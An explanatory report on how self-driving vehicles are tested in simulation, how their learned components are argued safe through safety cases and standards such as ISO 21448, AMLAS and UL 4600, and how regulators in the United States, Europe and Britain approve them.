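*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an open-source successor from the same research group, tested Autoware, a free self-driving program. It found a failure that TeraSim's designers had not scripted. When a simulated vehicle cut in, Autoware braked to a stop and then set off very slowly, and the vehicle behind ran into it. Autoware was not the main cause, but its hesitation made the crash more likely.

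Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose adding a set of planned tests similar to a human driving test. In *Part II* (2026), they report that Autoware showed only 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. These results provide very little evidence about commercial taxis. A few hundred miles of ordinary traffic would also expose a car this bad, so the results do not show how well the method works for a car that rarely crashes.

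Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which more than 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that unusual conditions are safe. If unusual conditions made up 5% of miles driven and 10% of crashes, a crash would be about twice as likely per mile in them as in ordinary driving.

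### How a neural network generates a test world

Many older simulators use a game engine, so people have to model each object and script its behavior. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings and generates the sensor data. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a typical loop. The simulation begins with part of a real recording. The driving software then chooses a movement, the simulator updates the car's position, and the world model generates what the cameras would show from there. The driving software responds to the new images, and the loop repeats.

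Interactive tests, in which the scene responds to the car, are harder than comparing the software's plans with a fixed recording. *LaWanle* (2026) cites interactive tests in which two learned driving models, UniAD and VAD, had to avoid a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. UniAD collided in 89% of the runs and VAD in 93%, and good results on recordings did not carry over to these tests.

The Waymo World Model can also generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo (2026) built it on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Tornadoes appear in videos even if no Waymo car has driven near one, so the model can place a tornado on a road and generate what the car's sensors might record.

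Engineers can set the simulated weather or time of day by describing it in words, rearrange the road and its traffic, or make the taxi take a different path than it did in a recorded drive. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into simulated camera and lidar data. Waymo's simulated examples include an elephant, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

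Waymo published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026, two months before one of its taxis drove into a flood in San Antonio. It is unclear whether Waymo had also simulated floods on faster roads. For those, the simulator would have needed not only to produce a realistic image but also to calculate how deep the water was and whether it could carry the taxi away.

### Do generated worlds predict what happens on the road?

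Waymo's description of its world model gives no figures on how closely the simulated taxi's behaviour matches a real one's. Other developers have published some evidence on this.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports tests of six versions of the company's driving software. The versions ranked in the same order in the generated world as in real cars for two kinds of mistake, dangerous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a better score in one test meant fewer mistakes in the other. This is encouraging, but with only six versions, the 95% range for the strength of the first correlation is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.99. A correct ranking also doesn't show how often each version would crash.

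*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checked the generated images more directly by comparing how the driving software responded to real camera images and to the simulation's versions of them. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 cm, and the decision to go or stop agreed for 99.0% of the images. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic for scenes like those in the recordings. Running the same check on a tornado would require real sensor data from one.

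The evidence for *X-World 1.6* is weaker still. Its developers also used the generated world to train their driving software, and they report only that the company's own road testers noticed improvements.

Longer simulations are harder to trust because each generated image builds on earlier ones. Sun and colleagues warn that unrealistic behaviour and violations of physics become more common as a generated video continues. Waymo acknowledges that keeping the quality stable is hard, but says a more efficient version of its model can simulate longer scenes realistically.

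### Where simulation and reality differ

A small error in simulated tyre grip can reverse a test result. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² and stops 5 m short of a lorry. If the real road allows only 5 m/s², the real car hits the lorry at about 4 m/s.

Other drivers' reactions are harder to model. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths whatever the car under test does. If that car brakes earlier than the original driver did, a recorded vehicle may run into it from behind, although a real driver would have slowed down. Modelled drivers can respond, but if they are too attentive, the simulation misses collisions that would happen on real roads. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes one attempt to improve this, using a program that looks up real crashes from similar scenes to guide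 the simulated traffic.

Simulated sensor data can also differ from real data, for example in noise and lighting. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a small car on indoor tracks to measure how much such differences matter in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran the same courses in reality, in a simulator and in mixed reality, where a real car drives on a real track and software adds virtual objects to its sensor data. They tested a neural network that steers from camera images and a conventional system that finds obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor. The table shows how many runs failed.

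| System and course | Real track | Simulator | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator wrongly failed a network that could drive the difficult course, then wrongly passed the same network for a room where it left the track every time. The numbers are small, but chance alone would produce a split as extreme as the one in the first row less than 1% of the time.

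To find out why the depth-sensor system failed only in reality, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight real runs, so the errors had come from perception. The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. At the same throttle settings, it travelled 30% too far, and its left turns were 45% too tight. The differences in perception affected the results more than these differences in motion.

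A toy-sized car in a simple simulator may exaggerate these differences. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though not necessarily to the same degree.

Few researchers trace the differences between simulation and reality from the sensors to a crash. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies for comparisons of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies covered at least two of these, and three covered all four.

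The review recommends reporting separately how often a car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and how often it fails in simulation but passes in reality. A single figure for agreement can be misleading. If a car fails 20 of 1,000 real tests but passes all 1,000 in simulation, the results agree 98% of the time even though the simulator missed every failure.

### Why activating every neuron proves little

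Some researchers have tried to avoid listing road conditions by measuring coverage inside the neural network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. It resembles code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage is useful for hand-written programs because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run, but it shows very little about a neural network, where almost any image runs the same lines.

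High neuron coverage, meaning that tests activate most of a network's neurons, can be far too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and it reports unusual behaviour found even after coverage had reached 100%. In *DeepXplore*, by contrast, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. Coverage therefore seems to depend heavily on the network and the threshold for counting a neuron as activated, as well as on how thorough the tests are.

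A more basic problem is that neurons work in combination. A neuron that responds to dark horizontal edges might activate for both a kerb and the shadow under a lorry. One image of a kerb is enough to count this neuron as covered but does not show whether the network recognises the lorry.

Researchers have since proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. The title of an earlier study, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), sums up the main objection to such measures. High coverage is poor evidence that a car is safe, though low coverage may point to inputs that the testers have neglected.

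### Can simulation find what nobody imagined?

The collision that Sun and colleagues found is a good argument for simulation because it shows that simulation can find unknown combinations of known events. People had programmed the sharp cut-in and the inattentive driver behind, each with a trigger condition and a probability, but they had not programmed the sequence or specified that Autoware would set off so slowly. World models may extend this ability to objects and weather that no engineer has modelled by hand.

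Critics object that a simulator can test only conditions that a person or a model can represent. How much this matters depends on the failure. A simulator could easily have produced the data spikes on Qantas 72 or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in front of Uber's car. Air France 447 supports the critics much more strongly, because scientists knew too little about high-altitude ice crystals to model them properly.

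World models weaken the objection but don't remove it. A video of an icy road shows what the ice looks like, but not how much grip the tyres have. Somebody also has to define what counts as a failure. A test that counts only collisions would pass a taxi that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone. A test that ends at the moment of impact would have missed Cruise's taxi dragging a pedestrian afterwards.

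A failure in simulation is also more useful than a pass. Engineers can try to recreate the failure on a track, and if it turns out to be a false alarm, they have only lost some time. A pass gives them no particular reason to check, so a failure that the simulation missed can remain hidden.

Developers can reduce this problem by repeating a random sample of the passed tests with a real car. If 300 repeated tests produce no failures, the share of false passes among all passes is probably below 1%, by the same formula as for a clean mileage record. This would be useful evidence about ordinary encounters, but it would not cover conditions that a test track cannot reproduce.

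## How do engineers argue that a learned controller is safe enough?

Engineers combine the results of driving, simulation and tests in a safety case, which sets out a structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For hand-written software, part of the argument traces each requirement to particular lines of code. A neural network has no such lines, so engineers argue from its training data and test results instead. Writing a safety case can expose missing evidence, but it can also give false comfort, as happened with a British military aircraft that caught fire in 2006, killing 14 people.

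### Analysing one hazard in two ways

Before arguing that a machine is safe, engineers analyse its hazards, the situations that could lead to harm. Suppose the hazard is that a driverless taxi drives into floodwater too deep to cross. A fault tree starts from this event and works back to its causes. It joins causes with AND if all of them must occur, and with OR if any one is enough:

taxi enters deep water = deep water on the route AND operating limits fail to keep the taxi away AND (perception misses the water OR the planner drives on OR the brakes fail)

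Suppose the operating limits fail to keep taxis away from 20% of deep floods. Of the floods a taxi reaches, perception misses 2%, the planner drives into another 1%, and the brakes fail at 0.001%. The share of floods that a taxi enters is then

0.2 × (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.006

or six in 1,000. A second set of brakes would barely change this, so the company should work on perception and planning.

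The multiplication assumes that the 2% miss rate also applies to the floods that get past the operating limits. But floods that arrive before any warning may come with the heaviest rain, when cameras work worst. If the perception system misses 10% of those floods, taxis enter 22 floods in 1,000. The miss rate is also much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a brake valve, because a manufacturer can count failures among thousands of identical valves.

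Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that fault trees and other older methods assume component failures cause accidents. Her colleague Thomas (2018) gives the counterexample of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its conventional software used wheel speed and the weight on the landing gear to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The software kept reverse thrust locked for nine seconds, as designed, and two people died. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons.

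Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the analysis into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen. For the flood, the control structure includes the taxi's software, the remote assistants, and the staff who close roads to the fleet.

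Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Here they are for the command to stop:

| Problem with the command | Flood example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The taxi detects deep water and drives on |
| Given when it causes danger | The taxi stops on a fast road for a shallow puddle |
| Too early or too late | The taxi brakes after its front wheels have entered the water |
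| Ended too soon or applied too long | The taxi stops, then drives on while the water is still deep |

The analyst then looks for reasons. Often the controller's process model, its internal record of the situation, is wrong. Even when every part works, the software may have recorded deep water as shallow, or staff may think a road closure has reached every taxi when it hasn't.

Leveson reports that STPA found more causes than older methods in controlled comparisons, though she developed it and has an interest in the result. A fault tree can also include an event in which no part breaks, such as the planner driving on, but only if the analyst thinks of it. STPA makes the analyst more likely to think of such events by providing a systematic way to search for them. STPA doesn't produce a probability, so a company that needs one has to calculate it separately.

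### A safety case for floodwater

A safety case links claims to evidence through arguments. The claim might be that a self-driving taxi stops for floods on fast roads, and the evidence that it stopped in 300 tests. Engineers then have to explain why those tests are good evidence about fast roads. If all 300 took place at 20 mph, the argument could be wrong even though the test results are accurate. Engineers often diagram these links in Goal Structuring Notation.

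No evidence can show that a taxi will never enter deep water, so the main claim needs a target. Suppose the company claims that its taxis will enter at most one in 1,000 deep floods on roads they would normally use. The fault tree's figure of six in 1,000 would miss this target.

If the operating limits keep taxis away from 80% of the floods, the taxis must enter no more than one in 200 of those they still reach. 600 tests without a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence, by the same formula as for a clean mileage record. Without the operating limits, the company would need 3,000 tests. The company can therefore do far less testing if it relies on several layers of protection, but it then needs evidence for each layer.

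| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Where the argument could break |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** the taxi detects deep water in time to stop | Tests with measured depths, by day and night, at every approved speed | The test floods are still and clear, while real ones are muddy and moving |
| **Decision:** the taxi stops if the water may be too deep, and stays stopped | Tests with uncertain depths and wrong answers from remote assistants, repeated for each software version | Another rule, such as clearing the way for traffic, overrides stopping |
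| **Operating limits:** taxis stay off roads that are about to flood | Records from past storms that compare the time of each closure with the time of the flood | The flood arrives before the weather alert |
| **Monitoring:** staff learn of every entry or near miss and restrict the fleet quickly | Counts of floods met and entered, and timed drills | The taxi does not record water that it failed to detect |

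Waymo's flood incidents show that these subclaims can fail separately. In San Antonio, the taxi detected the water but made the wrong decision. In Atlanta, the flood came before the alert that the operating limits depended on.

The subclaims also depend on one another. The 600 tests support the main claim only if the test floods resemble the floods that get past the operating limits, and those may be the sudden ones. If the company counts only the floods its taxis report, its monitoring will miss any flood the taxis fail to detect. The company needs another source, such as repair records or a simple water sensor under the car.

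A taxi can satisfy the flood claim and still block traffic, as happened in San Francisco in November 2026. The full safety case would need a separate claim about blocking roads, and evidence that a taxi can satisfy both claims at once. It would also have to cover rising water, in which a stopped taxi may not stay safe for long.

### What each standard adds

Several standards cover different parts of such an argument. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. ISO 26262, the equivalent for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a short circuit in the brake electronics. But ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* excludes the electronics' "nominal performance", meaning how well they work when nothing is broken.

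ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera system cannot judge the depth of water. According to ISO, it also covers foreseeable misuse and remote assistance that can affect the car's decisions. The standard therefore covers the case of a remote assistant who wrongly tells a taxi that a flooded road is passable.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the safety case as a whole and assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision. According to UL, the standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, which makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient one. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, an April 2026 paper, argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 alone are not enough for cars at Levels 3 to 5.

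ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with learned components in road vehicles. It covers wrong outputs from a trained model as well as hardware errors and mistakes in development, and it gives guidance on the quality and completeness of the data. "PAS" stands for "publicly available specification", which is more provisional than a full international standard.

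Most of these documents are changing. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Standard | Current edition | Next edition |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second, 2010 | Voting on main parts of the third closed on 13 November 2026 |
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | A 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 began on 14 October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Working draft in July 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | No newer edition listed |
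| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | ISO plans a revision |

The 61508 Association expects the new IEC 61508 in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The standard's software part will add requirements for regression testing and separate guidance on data-driven systems, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). But it leaves much of the detail on AI to other documents. Under a draft published by BSI, the British standards body, some kinds of AI software must also meet requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. At least one part of that specification was still a draft in April 2026, so makers of learned controllers for factories have less settled guidance than carmakers do.

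Operators of driverless mining trucks may eventually get a closer equivalent to ISO 21448. ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, now a committee draft, would apply the same approach to earth-moving machines. It could address problems such as trucks sliding on wet roads while working as designed.

### Why requirements cannot be traced to a neural network's code

In conventional software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. If a taxi must stop for water deeper than 15 cm, a reviewer can look for a line such as

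if depth > 0.15 then stop

and check that the software responds correctly at 14 cm and 16 cm. The reviewer can also look for code that no requirement explains, which may be a mistake.

This works for the line above, but the value of "depth" may come from a neural network, and none of the network's weights corresponds to a requirement. A reviewer can check that the network's arithmetic is correct and still not know whether it can recognise muddy water at dusk.

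The requirements are also harder to write. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a learned component to do and what they can specify. Developers often use the training data in place of the missing requirements, which works poorly for rare situations.

Hawkins and colleagues instead propose tracing each requirement through the data and the tests. Their method, AMLAS, has six stages, illustrated here with a network that detects floodwater.

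1. **Scope.** Engineers decide what the network must contribute to the safety of the whole car. At 40 mph on a wet road, a taxi that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 49 m to stop, so the network might have to detect water from 60 m away. If a conventional sensor can also detect the water, the network's requirement may be less strict.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into something measurable. The network might have to detect 99.75% of deep floods from 60 m, which uses up half of the one-in-200 failures allowed and leaves the rest for the planner and brakes. It must also work in different light and weather.
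3. **Data.** They specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For floods, that means images from the taxi's own camera height, taken by day and night, with depths measured by a gauge instead of guessed from a photograph.
4. **Learning.** Developers train the network, test it on data kept for this purpose, and revise it.
5. **Verification.** They test the finished network on a further set of data that played no part in its development.
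6. **Deployment.** They install the network in the car and test the two together, because a network that is accurate on a workstation may be too slow on the car's computer.

At every stage, the engineers also write the part of the safety case that explains why the evidence is good enough. If a later test fails, they may have to go back and change the data or the requirements.

Keeping separate data for verification prevents the common error of reporting a network's score on the same data used to choose it. Suppose developers train 20 networks that each miss 5% of floods, and test them all on 200 images of floods. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the best one will typically miss only about 2.5% of the test images by luck. Reporting that score would understate the network's true miss rate by about half.

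The balance requirements address another error that a high average can hide. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the patients in the training data were male. A flood network trained almost entirely on daytime images could likewise perform poorly at night.

AMLAS can begin only after someone else has decided how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues designed it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It is harder to apply to a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking, because that network may have no separate output for "flood" to check. Engineers would have to write requirements for the car's movements instead, and test them in far more situations.

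The method also produces a lot of documents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system, reports 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. This is a heavy burden for a company that retrains the network every few weeks, although it can automate some of the tests.

### Waymo's approach

Waymo has published more about how it builds its safety case than about the case itself. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, call their account "a methods paper, not a results paper". They divide hazards into those arising from the car's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. Examples would be a failed sensor, a decision to drive into water and a shortage of remote assistants, respectively.

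Waymo sets targets for overall rates, such as crashes per mile, and for particular events. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes a similar combination of "global" and "scenario-based" criteria. The school bus incidents showed that both kinds of target are necessary.

Favarò and colleagues then assess whether the argument is sound, whether the evidence is reliable and broad enough, and whether staff follow the process. After release, Waymo compares the fleet's performance with the targets it used to approve the release. The structure is sensible, but outsiders cannot check the flood argument without seeing the claims, targets and test results.

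Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the twelve criteria the company uses before releasing a safety-relevant software update, entering a new area or introducing a new vehicle. Staff use them to assess residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safety measures, and internal safety boards oversee the decision. The paper acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to make such a decision.

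Other developers have the same difficulty. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that the hardest part was deciding whether the evidence was sufficient, and participants reported no generally effective solution. One participant used structured safety arguments but still found it difficult to set an acceptable level of safety for the whole system. Even when a diagram shows which evidence supports a target of one flood in 1,000, developers still have to justify the target itself.

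Waymo (2025) also announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policies and interviewed staff, and found that the programme followed an industry guide and satisfied the international standard ISO 15026-2. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has and follows an organised process, but much weaker evidence that any particular claim about the taxis is true.

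The same announcement covered Waymo's remote assistance programme, which the auditors had visited for several days. A month later, the San Francisco blackout produced more requests than the remote assistants could answer promptly. The audit had compared policies and practices with an industry guide, so the delays do not necessarily mean it was wrong. A test of whether the team could handle hundreds of simultaneous requests would have been more relevant to the blackout.

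### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

People who set out to show that a system is safe may look harder for supporting evidence than for contrary evidence. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage this bias, and that engineers should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft with no learned controller. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had written a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

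*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and so the safety case became paperwork. BAE Systems left many hazards marked "Open" or "Unclassified", and Haddon-Cave concluded that it had deliberately not disclosed how many. The ministry's team and QinetiQ were falsely reassured.

The Nimrod's safety case is strong evidence that safety cases can hide danger, but confirmation bias was only part of the problem. The unfinished work and the failure to disclose it could have undermined any method of analysis. Avoiding safety cases wouldn't remove the bias. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged NASA from calculating such risks until after the Challenger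 disaster in 1986.

Supporters of safety cases accept some of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the objection that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible concern. They also point out that people could question the value of any safety activity in the same way. One engineer argues in the mailing-list post *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that the psychological term has a narrower meaning and does not apply to safety cases as critics suggest. Even if the term does not apply, selecting favourable evidence is still a danger.

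Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind their writers to manage risks rather than assume safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the organisation that uses them, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. That advice is hard to follow when the case for one neural network includes 34 pieces of evidence. A short main argument, with the detailed evidence kept separate, may be a reasonable compromise.

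### How to make a safety claim refutable

Independent reviewers can help if their job is to disprove the claim. A company could give an outside team access to its simulator and test track and ask it to find a flood that the taxi enters. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that reviewers need more than formal independence. They need access to the evidence, time to examine it, and the power to delay a release.

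Engineers can also record their doubts beside the claims they affect. AMLAS requires them to state assumptions and uncertainties. An entry might read, "None of the test floods had a strong current." The company then has to run another test, restrict where the taxis drive, or explain why the doubt is acceptable. An open entry should block the release. Otherwise it may be ignored, as the Nimrod's open hazards were.

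Finally, a company can decide before release which results on the road would refute a claim. Suppose it claims that its taxis enter at most one in 200 of the deep floods they reach, and the taxis reach 100 such floods in a year. If the claim is true, the chance of three or more entries is about 1.4%, so a third entry would be strong evidence against it.

The company should investigate and tighten operating limits after the first taxi drives into deep water, because waiting for three would be reckless. Near misses can provide an even earlier warning. If taxis are supposed to stop at least 10 m from floodwater, the company can count every stop closer than that. It should decide before release how many of these stops will trigger action, because afterwards it has a financial reason to explain bad results away.

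## What do regulators require for cars, aircraft and machines?

In the United States, a carmaker can put a self-driving car into service without first showing federal regulators that it drives safely. An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has accepted the evidence for its control software. In Europe, the rules for factory machines depend partly on whether a machine-learning component protects people. The table lists the main requirements as of December 2026.

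| Machine | Who must show what | To whom, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Car, United States | The maker certifies that the car meets federal equipment standards | Nobody in advance, though NHTSA can demand the evidence later |
| Car, EU | The maker shows with documents and tests that the model meets the technical rules | A national approval authority, before sale |
| Self-driving car, Britain | The company shows that the car can drive safely and legally without supervision | The government, before the car drives itself on public roads (full scheme planned for late 2027) |
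| Airliner | The maker shows that dangerous failures are rare enough | The FAA or its European counterpart, EASA, before passenger service |
| Factory machine, EU | The maker assesses the risks | An outside body for some machines, otherwise nobody in advance |
| Factory robot, United States | The employer keeps the workplace safe | Workplace inspectors, usually after installation |

### Self-certification in the United States

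The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets performance requirements, and carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The requirements cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how an automated driving system drives. Waymo built its existing fleet from ordinary cars with pedals and mirrors, so the cars can meet every federal standard without federal regulators examining the neural networks. Some states also require permits, which is why California could suspend Cruise's.

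Federal regulators mostly act after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. Examples include the investigations of Tesla's performance in fog and Waymo's behaviour around school buses. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones, with three links to videos as support (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).

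According to Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), IIHS complained that most companies don't report how many miles their automated cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the crash reports. IIHS also found no clear standard for which incidents companies must report.

### Zoox asks for permission

Amazon's Zoox builds a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox first certified on its own that the car met federal safety standards. NHTSA said the standards require certain controls for a human driver, such as a foot brake, and aids such as mirrors. Zoox maintained that its reading had been reasonable but applied for an exemption.

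In August 2025, NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate its cars on public roads without charging fares. The permission letter, from NHTSA (2025), contains much of what the ordinary rules lack:

- Zoox could operate no more than 50 cars at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving and met the agency.
- It had to report each car's mileage every month, as well as every unplanned request for help from a remote assistant.
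- It had to report within five business days if a car stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not continue without outside help.
- The cars could not operate in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke, or on flooded roads, except briefly when they met such conditions unexpectedly.

The last condition works only if somebody notices the smoke. Carrier Management reports that Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars in July 2026 because they might not detect heavy smoke. Zoox's staff could still keep the fleet away from known fires.

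Later that month, NHTSA granted Zoox a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, wipers and rear visibility. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and allows up to 2,500 cars a year. Zoox still needs state and local approval to charge fares. To qualify for the exemption, the car legally had to be at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the equipment passed easily, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately.

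NHTSA will issue Zoox operating permissions that can expand as the technology matures. In effect, Zoox has to earn in stages its operating domain, meaning the places and conditions in which its cars may drive. Companies whose cars have the usual controls choose their own domains, subject to state rules. Zoox's software came under closer federal supervision than Waymo's because Zoox's cars have no brake pedal, although a pedal has nothing to do with how well either system recognises pedestrians.

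Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objected that Zoox had offered promises but no data showing that its cars could operate safely. Some of Zoox's supporting documents are confidential, so outsiders cannot fully judge how much evidence NHTSA had.

### Tesla certifies itself

Tesla took the other route with its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without permanently attached pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. It certified that the car met all applicable standards and put a small number into service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will consider how far the certification relied on Tesla's deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

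A week later, the agency sent Tesla 21 requests that it must answer under oath. One concerns a rule that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). The agency also asked whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it did, removing them could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

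Tesla has a reasonable argument that the brake pedal rule serves no purpose in a car that nobody drives, and NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to drop the requirement for such cars. But Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency says existing standards stay in force until it has finished changing them. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that self-certification is the normal American procedure. The dispute is over whether it can cover a car that lacks controls the standards describe.

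Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. Its public reply was one sentence claiming that the entire file was confidential, so the public cannot see its answers, though NHTSA still can. The inquiry concerns certification, so even a complete answer might reveal little about how the Cybercab copes with fog or an overturned lorry. Tesla could satisfy the brake rule by fitting a pedal, without changing the driving software.

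### Is there a federal law on self-driving cars?

The United States has no federal statute specifically on self-driving vehicle safety. The leading bill for cars, the SELF DRIVE Act, passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that one of its two original sponsors, Debbie Dingell, voted against the draft, and that members disagreed about how far it should limit states' powers. The bill would require companies to write a safety case. OOIDA, an association of American truck drivers, objects that the government would not have to verify the safety case before the vehicles went into service, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*.

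A bill for driverless lorries has more support. The House transport committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May, as part of a $580 billion highway bill. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring makers to show, through a safety case, that a driverless lorry is at least as safe as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). In July, the committee's chairman postponed the full House vote until after August. Neither bill appeared to have become law by early December, and both will lapse if they are not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

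NHTSA is also working on its own standard. It wants to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars and tests to measure them, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a car passes. That is fair to manufacturers, but developers can prepare for every test on a fixed list, and the list may leave out a dangerous situation.

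### Approval before sale in Europe

Most European countries use type approval. The maker gives a national authority documents and sample vehicles, and a technical service tests the vehicles. The authority must approve the model before anyone can buy it. Countries that apply the same UN regulation accept one another's approvals under it.

Since 2022, the EU has had rules for approving cars that drive without supervision. The approval authority audits how the company manages safety, reviews its safety evidence and has the car tested on tracks and roads. After approval, the company must report safety problems. The EU initially limited approvals to small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of each type a year.

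A UN regulation would extend this approach to many more countries. The UN's working group on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft combines an audit of the company, a safety case, physical tests and monitoring in service. UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so authorities could not yet approve a car under this one in December 2026. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, which do not use type approval.

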